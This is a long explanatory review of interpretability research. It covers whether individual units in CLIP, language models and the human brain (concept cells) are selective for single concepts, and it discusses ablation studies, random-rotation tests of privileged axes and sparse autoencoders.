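Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied how selectivity changes as models grow. They compared MLP units in separately trained transformers and kept pairs in which each unit was the other's closest match. The number of matched units grew roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units would have about four times as many matched ones.

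For OpenCLIP, a family of openly available CLIP models, the researchers showed the language model GPT-5.4 the top 20 images for each of several hundred units and asked whether the images shared a single visual feature. As the models got larger, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" for more of the matched units and for fewer of the others. If this is right, larger models have more clean units, and cleaner ones, but these are a shrinking minority of all units. This partly supports both sides of the dispute, although the top 20 images again give no information about weaker responses.

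Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which a network has limited capacity to separate features from one another. Separating a feature reduces the network's error, but with diminishing returns, and a few features matter much more than the rest. The network therefore does best by giving the most important features their own units and leaving the others mixed. As the network grows, more features get their own units, but their number grows more slowly than the total number of units. Elhage and colleagues saw a similar pattern in toy networks, where the most important features got their own units first.

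They also tested one matched unit in a language model, Pythia-6.9B, with a method that does measure recall. They took a collection of code in several programming languages, ranked the functions by how strongly they activated the unit, and kept the top-ranked ones until their total text matched the amount of JavaScript in the collection. This selection had an F1 score of 0.98 for JavaScript. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so both must have been very high. An unmatched unit that also activates on JavaScript text scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for a random selection.

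So a single unit can have both high precision and high recall, at least in a language model. This example is favourable, because Dravid and colleagues chose the unit for its response to JavaScript and, judging by the random score, JavaScript probably made up about 6% of the collection, a far larger share than monarch butterflies make up in ImageNet. The unmatched unit scored low even though both units had seemed to respond to the same thing.

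### Do selective units matter more?

A unit can respond selectively to a concept without mattering much to the network's output. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in three image classifiers by setting one unit at a time to zero and measuring how much the loss increased. They compared this increase with the unit's class selectivity index.

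In a network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective units were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective units may be misleading, but noted that their results for class selectivity might not carry over to feature selectivity. A unit may be very selective for wheels, for example, but have a low class selectivity index because many classes of vehicle have wheels.

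Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. In a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, they removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and by 15% for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit reduced accuracy on waterfalls by 50%. Overall accuracy could hardly have revealed such losses, because even a loss of 50 percentage points in one class changes the average over 365 equally common classes by less than 0.14 points.

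For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit reduced accuracy by over 10% for at least one class. Some of these drops could be chance, since Zhou and colleagues looked for the largest of 365 changes for each unit. However, in the units they displayed, the classes that lost the most accuracy matched the images that activated the unit. Removing the five most important units for a class reduced its accuracy by about 28% on average, while removing random units made almost no difference. A unit's class selectivity was a poor predictor of the overall loss in accuracy but a good predictor of the loss for its worst-affected class.

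The two papers therefore agree about the measurements but define importance differently. Zhou and colleagues' definition is more relevant to CLIP, because we wouldn't expect a Trump unit to help with photographs of dogs. Removing the unit would presumably have almost no effect on ImageNet accuracy, even if the model relied on it heavily for pictures of Trump.

Removing a unit from a trained network also can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised the units' average class selectivity index. In a ResNet-18 trained on a small version of ImageNet, penalising selectivity increased accuracy by more than 2%. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and by a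 factor of about 20 with a drop in accuracy of about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network.

Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the networks had kept the same selectivity in directions that mix several units, and concluded that the penalty had mostly suppressed it there too. This is strong evidence that image classifiers can work without class-selective units. Networks that have such units may still use them, however, and the result concerns networks trained on fixed labels, whereas CLIP learned from captions that name people and places. Timing may also matter, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity is important for learning during the first passes through the data.

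More recent work suggests that the importance of single units may be very hard to measure in large models. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that removed single MLP units from a language model with 250,880 of them and measured how well the model then predicted the text of its step-by-step reasoning. The median effect was about a quarter the size of the change that rounding alone could cause. When the researchers ranked the units on two halves of their data, the rankings had a correlation of only 0.059. But the effect was averaged over many words, so, like a change in overall accuracy, it could be small even for a unit that matters a great deal for a few of them.

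Strong activation is not a reliable sign of importance either. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports that in the late layers of a vision transformer, the most active features were less and less often the ones that drove the classification, and even came to work against it. Many labels for units are based on strong activations, so a label needs a separate test of how the unit affects the output.

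### Concept cells in the human brain

Goh and colleagues based their comparison with the brain on recordings from the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes there in people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin. Fine wires at the electrode tips can record single neurons while the patient looks at pictures. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Leila Reddy and colleagues reported in *Nature* that some of these neurons respond to one person or place across very different pictures. Goh and colleagues compared the Spider-Man unit to one of them, the Halle Berry neuron. Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*, recall that this neuron responded even to photographs of Berry dressed as Catwoman.

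Neuroscientists now call such neurons *concept cells*. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) write in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* that these cells can respond to both spoken and written names.

*Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) gives a good idea of how common concept neurons are. The researchers recorded 1,415 neurons in 17 patients, although for 659 of these, the recording could not separate one neuron from its close neighbours. In the morning, they showed each patient 100 to 150 pictures, six times each, and chose up to 12 that seemed to activate at least one neuron. In the evening, they tested these pictures again, together with the written names.

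Of the 339 neurons that responded to at least one picture, 314 responded to exactly one. Of these 314, 86 also responded to the matching written name, which made them concept cells by the study's definition. These 86 were 6% of all the recorded neurons. Concept cells made up a much larger share of the selective neurons in the amygdala (43%) and the hippocampus (32%) than in the nearby parahippocampal cortex (12%). Many of the other neurons might have responded to something the patients did not see.

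*Dataset of human-single neuron activity during a Sternberg working memory task*, with 1,809 neurons from 21 patients, also reproduces the selectivity of concept cells. Some of these cells stay active while a person keeps an image in mind after it disappears.

### Are they grandmother cells?

A neuron that responds to only one of about 125 pictures may still represent many things, because the test is too small to rule this out. Suppose a person can recognise 20,000 people, places and objects, and a neuron responds to 100 of them. If researchers show 125 familiar things chosen at random, the neuron has a 53% chance of responding to none, a 34% chance of responding to exactly one, and a 13% chance of responding to more. About 72% of such neurons that respond at all would therefore appear to respond to only one thing, although each responds to 100.

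The number of successful recordings also makes it unlikely that just one neuron responds to each person or thing. Niediek and colleagues recorded an average of 83 neurons per patient, in a region with many millions. If only one of those millions responded to a given cartoon character, the electrodes would almost never record from it. Each concept must activate a large number of neurons, most of which probably also respond to other things. This is a sparse code, but its neurons are not grandmother cells in the strict sense.

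Goh and colleagues describe one Trump unit in each CLIP model, out of a few thousand units in the layer. Other units may respond to him more weakly, but in this respect CLIP is unexpectedly closer than the brain to the old idea of one cell per person.

The Trump unit also responds to Pence, so whether it counts as a grandmother cell depends on the definition. Gale and colleagues describe widespread confusion about the definition, since some researchers allow a grandmother cell to respond to several categories as long as it responds most strongly to one. The Trump unit and many concept cells would probably meet that definition.

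Jeffrey Bowers, who worked on the AlexNet study, and his colleagues have argued that networks develop highly selective units when they must represent several things at once, because overlapping patterns can blend into an ambiguous mixture. He calls this problem the "superposition catastrophe". (It concerns things that are active together, whereas Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" for a way of storing features.) Gale and colleagues report that his group trained small recurrent networks to recall words, and that some units became perfectly selective for one letter or word when the networks had to recall a series of words, but none did when they learned words one at a time.

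This could help explain why CLIP has more recognisable units than AlexNet. A caption may mention a person, a place and an event, so CLIP often has to represent several things in one image, whereas AlexNet only had to name one object. But the recurrent networks were tiny by comparison, and CLIP differs from AlexNet in many other ways, including its size and the amount of training data.

### How far the comparison with the brain goes

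Concept cells and CLIP's multimodal units are most alike in their invariance across formats. Both can respond to different photographs of a person and to the person's written name, even though the name looks almost nothing like the photographs.

CLIP units and human neurons also have similar associations. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe a neuron that responded to photographs of the actor Mr. T and to his written name. It also responded to Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three appeared in the *Rocky* films. CLIP's Trump unit similarly responds to Pence. However, the Trump unit's responses roughly follow how closely people are associated with Trump in public, whereas the neuron's response to one co-star but not the other looks more like the result of a particular patient's experience.

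Concept cells can also change quickly. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe experiments in which neurons that responded to one picture began to respond to a second, unrelated one after the patient learned to connect the two. In about half the cases, the new response came as fast as the old one, which suggests that the neuron's own tuning had changed. CLIP's weights are fixed after training, so showing it Trump next to a stranger does not make the Trump unit respond to the stranger later.

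Concept cells seem to be involved in memory, and CLIP has no memory of this kind. Niediek and colleagues turned each patient's pictures into a short story and asked the patient to recall the pictures in order. Concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala became more active in the five seconds before their preferred picture appeared, even though nothing related to it was on the screen. CLIP's image encoder has no activations until it receives an image.

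Arruda and Quian Quiroga suggest that the hippocampus stores sparse, arbitrary links between things a person has experienced together, while the outer parts of the brain store general knowledge in ordered categories. If they are right, some of CLIP's structure looks less like the hippocampus than Goh and colleagues' comparison implies. For example, the bird unit serves as evidence for jays, magpies and eagles, so it belongs to the kind of hierarchy that Arruda and Quian Quiroga associate with general knowledge.

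A recent study proposed that some apparently conceptual responses in human neurons come from "feature neurons", whose activity follows visual similarity between faces. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the responses came after about 438 milliseconds, too late for visual perception, and that the study showed each picture only once and counted activity two standard deviations above the baseline as a response. If the baseline activity followed a bell curve, about two in every hundred pictures would pass that test by chance. These objections are reasonable, but Quian Quiroga helped to discover concept cells and is not a neutral judge. Feature neurons could not easily explain responses to written names, though they might explain responses in neurons tested only with faces.

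The quality of the evidence also differs. Goh and colleagues could run millions of images through CLIP, measure any unit, and change a unit's activation to see what happened. Recordings from patients cover a few dozen neurons at a time, in places chosen for medical reasons, and use about a hundred pictures. Researchers can in principle estimate a CLIP unit's precision and recall on natural images, but they have no comparable collection of responses for a concept cell.

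### CLIP and the hippocampus in a brain scanner

Choksi and colleagues asked whether CLIP resembles the hippocampus more than a purely visual network does. They used existing fMRI data from five people who had each seen 50 photographs 35 times. fMRI measures changes in blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels. For each of the 1,225 pairs of photographs, the researchers calculated how different the two patterns of voxel activity were in a brain region, and how different the two patterns of activation were in each network. They then correlated the brain region's differences with each network's to measure how similar the representations were.

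Most voxels in the hippocampus carried no reliable information about the pictures. When Choksi and colleagues used all of them, the participants' results did not agree with one another. They therefore kept the 30 voxels with the strongest responses, the number that gave the highest agreement. As a group, the four multimodal networks they tested, including CLIP, matched the hippocampus significantly better than either the group of eight visual networks or the group of three language models.

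CLIP alone was not significantly better than an ordinary ResNet-50, which Choksi and colleagues suggest was because they had too few participants. If each participant counts as one observation, the two-sided version of their test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625 with five people, so even a perfectly consistent difference would have missed the usual threshold of 0.05. The result for the groups is also hard to attribute to multimodal training alone, because the networks differed in their training data and objectives. All the pictures were photographs, so the study did not test whether the brain or the networks respond similarly to a photograph and a written name.

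Choksi and colleagues acknowledge that fMRI cannot pick out single concept cells. A voxel combines the activity of a very large number of neurons. Arruda and Quian Quiroga point out that neighbouring neurons in this region usually respond to unrelated things, so the combined signal does not show what each neuron responds to.

Even with better scanners, the method could not show whether a network's individual units are selective, because it compares only the differences between whole patterns. Rotating a network's activations leaves ordinary distances between patterns unchanged, as in the two-unit example with concepts A and B. Choksi and colleagues used a distance based on correlation, which first subtracts each pattern's average, but many rotations that thoroughly mix the units leave this distance unchanged too. A network with a separate unit for each concept could therefore match the hippocampus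 just as well as a rotated copy in which no unit has a recognisable meaning.

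## Whether other directions would look just as meaningful

The Trump unit is evidence that concepts align with single units only if other axes in the same layer are less meaningful. Suppose someone rotated the 2,560 axes of RN50x4's last convolutional layer at random, then examined the new axes as thoroughly as Goh and colleagues examined the units. If they also found a Trump axis and a hundred region axes, the units would have no special status. Goh and colleagues thought single units were more interpretable than random directions, but this was an impression from working with the model. Other researchers have measured the difference in other networks, and two early experiments led to opposite conclusions.

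### Top images for random directions

In 2013, people usually interpreted a unit by looking at the images that activated it most. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, pointed out that this assumes the unit axes are special. If φ(*x*) is a layer's activations and *e*ᵢ is the vector with a 1 in position *i* and zeros elsewhere, the usual method finds the images that maximise φ(*x*) · *e*ᵢ. Szegedy and colleagues replaced *e*ᵢ with a random vector *v*, which mixes all the units.

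In a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the images that activated one unit most strongly shared a round stroke at the bottom, and the top images for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, with photographs from ImageNet, each set of top images also seemed to have something in common, whether it came from a unit or a random direction. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations, and that individual units are no better than random directions for inspecting it.

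The evidence was a few rows of pictures judged by eye, with no count of how many units or directions produced coherent rows. On MNIST, the rows were likely to look coherent anyway. Images of the same digit produce similar activations, so whichever digit lies furthest along a direction tends to fill most of the top places. Several of the published rows, for both units and random directions, consist almost entirely of one digit, and it is easy to find a stroke that nine 2s share. The standard for a shared property was also loose, since one random direction counted as sensitive to an "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke".

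### Counting concepts before and after a rotation

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced visual judgement with a fixed scoring rule. They combined several collections of images in which people had marked objects, parts, materials, colours, textures and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. This gave 1,197 concepts. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all image positions, and treated the area above the threshold as the unit's guess about where something is. The score of unit *k* for concept *c* is

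$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

where *M*ₖ is the area in which the unit exceeds its threshold, *L*ᶜ is the area that people marked as the concept, and the sums run over the images. A unit counted as a detector if its best score was above 0.04. This is a low bar. If the two areas have the same total size, they need to share only about 8% of it. Still, human raters mostly accepted the resulting labels in the layer used for the rotation test. For the units that people could interpret there, they found 71% of the automatic labels descriptive, compared with 91% of labels written by people.

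That layer was conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene, and it has 256 units. Bau and colleagues multiplied its activations *f*(*x*) by a random rotation *Q* and scored the 256 new axes in the same way. The rotation loses no information, since later layers could reverse it and give exactly the same outputs.

After a full random rotation, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, *Q*^α, where α = 0 is no rotation and α = 1 is the full one, and the number fell further as the rotation grew. If most directions corresponded to interpretable concepts, a rotation would have replaced some concepts with others but left the total roughly the same. In this layer, then, the units matched nameable concepts much better than random axes did.

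### Why the two experiments disagree

The measurements are easier to reconcile than the conclusions. A fifth as many concepts had a detector after the rotation as before, so someone who looked at a few random directions could easily have found some with a clear meaning. Szegedy and colleagues did not count them, so they could have noticed only a very large difference between random directions and single units.

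Szegedy and colleagues also used an easier test. They looked only at the images that activated a direction most, and the direction could pass if those images were alike in any way. Even AlexNet's mediocre butterfly detector seemed almost perfect when judged by its top images. To pass the 2017 test, an axis usually had to be active in the part of the image that showed a concept from a predefined list. The networks and layers differed too, and Szegedy and colleagues studied the last feature layer before the classifier.

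Bau and colleagues counted distinct concepts, not the axes that matched one. If 100 rotated axes passed the threshold but all of them matched sky, grass or buildings, the count would be three. The 80% drop therefore doesn't show that four fifths of the axes became uninterpretable, since it could have happened either because most rotated axes matched nothing or because many matched the same few common concepts.

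The method would miss the central disputed units if it were applied to CLIP unchanged. Bau and colleagues warn that a unit scores badly if the concept it responds to is missing from the labelled images, and their categories don't include individual people or countries. For example, a unit that detects Donald Trump perfectly might be scored as a weak detector of hair or neckties.

### Matching axes between networks

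Comparing two networks avoids the need for a list of concepts. If separately trained networks develop similar units, then each unit in one should have a close counterpart in the other, and rotating one of the networks should spoil the match. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, used this idea on brains as well as artificial networks. They published the full study under the same title in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. The matching score works as follows:

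1. Show the same stimuli to a source system and a target system.
2. On some of the stimuli, match each target unit to the one source unit whose responses correlate with it most strongly, whether positively or negatively.
3. On other stimuli, measure the correlation within each matched pair and average over the target units.
4. Rotate the source's activations at random and repeat the matching and scoring.

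Suppose two networks each have one unit for concept A and one for concept B, and the two concepts vary independently and by the same amount. The matching score is 1. If we rotate one network by 45 degrees, each of its axes becomes an equal mixture of A and B, so its correlation with the best-matching unit in the other network is only 0.71. A method that predicts each unit in one network from a weighted combination of all the units in the other would score perfectly before and after the rotation, so it cannot detect whether the axes agree, and neither can the distance-based comparison of CLIP with the hippocampus.

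Khosla and colleagues found consistent axes between the brains of different individuals, between artificial networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same sense. They also report that these axes need fewer active units and less wiring to later stages. De Varda and colleagues report that the native axes in human perceptual cortex and convolutional networks come fairly close to the best match any rotation could achieve.

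This result lends some support to the case for single units, because RN50x4's image encoder is also a convolutional network. But the 2025 abstract does not name the networks, describing them only as deep convolutional networks trained on natural sensory stimuli, and its "different training objectives" may not include matching images with captions. The result is a reason to expect the same of CLIP, but it is not a measurement of CLIP.

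In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) investigated why networks would share axes. They trained 180 small networks to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, with an extra loss term that pushed one layer of each network towards or away from the axes of a reference network. For every layer, the networks pushed towards the reference axes were more accurate, and the difference was larger in deeper layers. Srivastava and colleagues take this as support for the idea that nonlinear functions such as ReLU make some axes more useful than others.

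However, the experiment's alignment measure reflects both the tuning of single units and the information in the whole population. Pushing a network away from the reference may therefore have removed useful information, which would lower its accuracy even if the choice of axes didn't matter. It would be better to push networks towards a rotated copy of the reference, which contains the same information along different axes.

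### Partially canonical axes in language models

De Varda and colleagues applied the same matching score to 12 language models from six families. They showed the models 627 sentences and matched units in both directions between Pythia-160M, the reference, and the other models. The average correlation was 0.27 with the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. They also matched the models' units to brain scans of people reading the same sentences, and to nameable features of words and sentences. The table gives the drop in average correlation after a random rotation.

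| What the units were matched to | Drop after rotation | Comparisons with a drop |
|---|---|---|
| Units of other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, 243 sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct category words (caterpillars are insects) | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
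| Ratings of how strongly people sense a thing | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Ratings of a word's emotional tone | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The differences are consistent but small. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7.3% of a unit's variance, and 0.25 for about 6.3%, so a random axis captures most of what a native unit shares with its counterpart. Presumably a few broad patterns of variation affect many units, and any axis picks up some of them.

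The researchers also trained a rotation to maximize the matching score, then tested it on new stimuli. The rotated axes scored higher than the native axes for all 12 models and all eight targets, by a wide margin for features and other models and a narrower one for the brain data. The researchers call the native axes *partially canonical* because a random rotation changes the score, which it wouldn't if the axes were arbitrary, but a trained rotation can still improve it.

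The units scored below the best rotation on the feature tasks, which is hardly surprising. There were only 16 of these tasks and each model has hundreds of axes, so a trained rotation can easily give each feature its own axis. A single rotation fitted to all 16 tasks did score as well as separate ones. The gap is more informative for pairs of models, because one rotation then has to fit hundreds of target units at once. That gap suggests that the models share a good deal of structure that is not aligned with their individual units.

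### Axes that recur and axes that match a concept

An axis can be special because it recurs, meaning that separately trained networks develop an axis with nearly the same responses, or because it matches a concept that people have a name for. These properties are easy to confuse, but an axis can have one without the other. For example, a unit for a minor celebrity might appear in only one CLIP model, while a unit with a strange mixture of responses that fits no named concept might appear in every model. CLIP's Australia unit both recurs and matches a named concept.

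Bau and colleagues measured only whether axes match concepts. Matching one network with another shows whether the same axes recur, but not whether they match concepts. De Varda and colleagues tested both and found a modest advantage for native axes each time. Neither test requires a unit to have a single meaning.

De Varda and colleagues tracked the advantage of native over rotated axes during training in pairs of Pythia models that differed in their random starting values and the order of their training data. It rose from about 0.003, which was indistinguishable from zero, to an average of 0.014, so the models seem to have learned most of it. But an advantage over random axes does not mean that different networks learn the same units. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* reports that even wide networks trained from different random starting values do not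 converge on a single basis.

The two results are compatible. If one unit in ten had a close counterpart in the other network and the rest had none, a rotation would disrupt those few matches. The native axes would therefore match better than rotated ones, even though most units would still differ between the networks.

### Why the language results carry over only by analogy

De Varda and colleagues studied the residual stream, which lacks the ReLU that makes concepts more likely to align with CLIP's multimodal units. The closest comparison to their language result would be the residual stream of CLIP's transformer models, where nobody had claimed to find a Trump unit as of 2021.

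De Varda and colleagues suggest that the small advantage in the residual stream may come from the Adam optimiser, whose updates depend on the choice of axes. MLP units have a privileged basis, and a residual stream coordinate that receives most of its input from a few of them may take on some of their tuning. They have not tested this.

They also suggest that axes are less canonical in language models than in vision networks because language requires reusing the same activations for grammar, meaning and reasoning. The difference in layers seems at least as good an explanation. The theory of Yamins and Nayebi predicts shared units only where a nonlinearity acts on each unit, which excludes the residual stream. Running the same test on the MLP units of the 12 language models could separate the explanations. If the advantage of native axes became much larger there, language itself would not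 be the main cause.

All this makes an advantage larger than 0.02 plausible for the multimodal units, but it is not enough to estimate the size. The researchers also tested the language models on whole sentences and averaged the activations over the words, whereas a test of CLIP would use images. And an average over all units may be a poor guide to the few that respond to people or places.

### How to run the test on CLIP

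Goh and colleagues counted 64 units whose top five words were all geographic. This count is the easiest place to start because anyone can apply the same rule to other axes. A researcher could rotate the activations at random, find the top five words for each of the 2,560 new axes, and count the axes whose words are all on the same list of geographic terms. Repeating this for ten or more rotations would show how much the count varies by chance.

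If the rotated axes typically gave five region axes, the 64 units would be strong evidence of alignment. If they gave 60, the original count would mostly reflect how large a part geography plays in the layer. The second outcome is plausible because place names are numerous and produce related activations, so any direction that happens to favour them could have five of them at the top.

Differences in scale and sign could bias the comparison between units and rotated axes. Some units' activations vary more than others', and without rescaling, the most variable units would dominate every rotated axis. For a similar reason, De Varda and colleagues excluded a few tokens, mostly at the start of a sentence, whose very large activations inflated the results. Rotated axes can also take large negative values, which units after a ReLU cannot, so searching both ends of each axis but only one end of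 each unit would give the axes twice as many chances to look meaningful.

Person units need a stricter procedure, because Goh and colleagues found them by looking at images and recognising who was in them. For a fair test, researchers would need to

- choose a list of people before looking at any activations
- collect photographs, drawings and images of the written name for each, along with pictures of associates and of other people in similar settings
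- use half of the images to find the best axis for each person, separately among the native axes and among those of each rotation
- use the other half to check whether that axis responds in all three formats and stays low for the comparison pictures.

If people also label the axes, they should not know which ones are rotated. The rotated and unrotated sets must have the same number of axes, because the best of 2,560 axes will look impressive even when there is little to find.

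We can roughly estimate what such a search would find under different kinds of code. Suppose the units vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and pictures of a person shift the layer's activations by a total distance of 30. The table shows how the response along the best axis depends on the number of units that share the shift equally.

| Units sharing the shift | Best single unit | Best of 2,560 random axes | Best possible direction |
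|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | about 2 | 30 |
| 10 | 9.5 | about 2 | 30 |
| 100 | 3 | about 2 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | about 2 | 30 |

The random axes do equally well in every row because a random rotation is equally likely to point them in any direction. Their best response is about 7% of the total distance, which is the largest cosine expected among 2,560 random axes. The units do better than the random axes when about 200 or fewer units share the response, and worse when more do.

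So a clear advantage for the native axes would show that they are not arbitrary, but the code could still spread each person over 100 units. To tell the first row from the third, researchers would also need to estimate the best possible direction from the labelled pictures. If a Trump unit reached 30 standard deviations and the best direction was not much higher, the code for him would be close to one unit for one person. For Mike Pence, the gap between the best unit and the best direction would probably be much wider. Real units are correlated, so the actual numbers would differ from those in the table, but the same comparisons would apply.

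Matching units between CLIP models would complement this by testing whether the same axes appear in each. Dravid and colleagues have already matched units between separately trained transformers, including OpenCLIP models, so the test is practical. Researchers would need to report the scores unit by unit, because the average, which the language study reports, would not distinguish a few strongly aligned units from a slight alignment of them all. For example, RN50x4 has roughly 100 region units. If a rotation lowered the correlation for each of these by 0.5 and left every other unit unchanged, the average over 2,560 units would fall by only 0.02, about as much as it did in the language models.

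## Sparse dictionaries compared with native units in CLIP transformers

A random rotation is a weak baseline for a model's native units, because the rotated axes aren't chosen for their meaning. A sparse autoencoder provides a stronger baseline because it searches for meaningful directions. In one of CLIP's transformer models, the best of these directions score up to 1.00 on a measure of how specific they are to one concept, while the native units score about 0.01. However, much of this gap comes from how the measure handles units that are rarely close to zero. These native units are also of a different kind from the ones that respond to Trump or Australia.

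### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary of directions. Each entry is called a *latent*. For an activation vector *x*, it computes

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}z + b$$

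The encoder turns *x* into a code *z*, which has one number per latent. The decoder multiplies each number by the direction of its latent and adds up the results to get *x̂*, a reconstruction of *x*. The vector *b* is a learned offset. In the simplest version, σ is a ReLU and training reduces

$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the latents' activations, so it favours codes in which most are zero. A TopK autoencoder drops this term and keeps only the *K* largest activations for each input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some images can use more latents than others. A Matryoshka autoencoder is also trained to reconstruct *x* from its first few latents alone, which encourages those latents to represent broad concepts.

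Suppose a layer has two units and represents concepts A, B and C as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit responds to all three concepts, positively to A and negatively to B and C, and the second responds to B and C with opposite signs. A sparse dictionary can give each concept a latent whose encoder weights are that concept's direction. For an image of A, the three latents compute 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0. Images of B and C likewise activate only their own latents.

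A latent is cleaner than a native unit if it has higher precision and recall for some concept, but this doesn't show that the model uses the latent. The dictionary is trained to reconstruct activations accurately from a few latents, and its loss doesn't depend on what later layers do with those activations.

### The monosemanticity score

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained such dictionaries on a high-resolution version of CLIP ViT-L/14, using ImageNet photographs. They used the class token's 1,024-coordinate activations after layers 11, 17, 22 and 23, and the 768-coordinate final embedding. Each dictionary had between 1 and 64 times as many latents as its input had coordinates, with about 20 active per image.

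To compare latents with native units, they measured how similar the images that activate each one are. They first rescaled its activations so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. Writing *ã*ₙ for the rescaled activation on image *n*, the score is

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}$$

Here *s*ₙₘ is the cosine similarity of images *n* and *m* according to DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions. Suppose three images have activations of 1, 1 and 0.1. If the first two have a similarity of 0.9 and the other pairs have a similarity of 0, the score is 0.9/(1 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 0.75.

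The table shows results for dictionaries with as many latents as the layer has coordinates. The averages come from the preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025).

| Layer | Best native unit | Best BatchTopK latent | Best Matryoshka latent | Average latent (BatchTopK, Matryoshka) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.03, 0.05 |
| 17 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.05, 0.09 |
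| 22 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.14, 0.17 |
| 23 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.15, 0.17 |
| Embedding | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.12, 0.16 |

In the dictionaries with 64 times as many latents, the best latent scored 1.00 in every layer. The average latent scored far lower, but above the average of 0.0135 for native units.

Pach and colleagues also tested whether people agree with the score. For each question, they randomly selected two units or latents and showed people the 16 images that most activated each one. They then asked which set of images looked more similar and focused on the same thing. Three people answered each of 1,000 questions. The majority agreed with the score in 82.8% of cases. This figure gives equal weight to small and large differences in score. Agreement rose from 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 to 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

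So the score is a good guide to large differences between sets of top images but a poor guide to small ones, such as the one between the average native unit and the average latent in layer 11. The published figures also group the pairs by difference in score, so they don't show how often people preferred a latent's images to a native unit's.

### Why the native units all score 0.01

The native units' scores are suspiciously uniform. They average 0.0135 in all five places, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. The best native units in three other image encoders, SigLIP, AIMv2 and WebSSL, also score 0.01. The units of four models are unlikely to mix concepts to the same degree, so the scores may not measure that mixing reliably.

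A simpler explanation is that two random ImageNet photographs have an average DINOv2 similarity of about 0.0135, and that these units' scores reflect little more than this baseline. When the preprint compares the images with a smaller CLIP model instead of DINOv2, the average native unit scores 0.48, again with hardly any variation, and the average latent scores between 0.52 and 0.63.

The likely cause is the rescaling. A coordinate of the residual stream can be positive or negative, and most images presumably fall near the middle of its range. Their rescaled activations are well above 0, so almost every pair of images counts towards the score. A latent is exactly 0 for most images, so pairs that include those images don't count.

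An invented example shows how much this matters. Out of 50,000 images, 50 show a certain person and have a rescaled activation of 1. Pairs of these 50 images have an average similarity of 0.8, and all other pairs average 0.0135. One of the remaining images has an activation of 0, and the others share the value in the left-hand column.

| Activation for the other images | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0135 |
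| 0.1 | 0.0136 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 0.001 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.80 |

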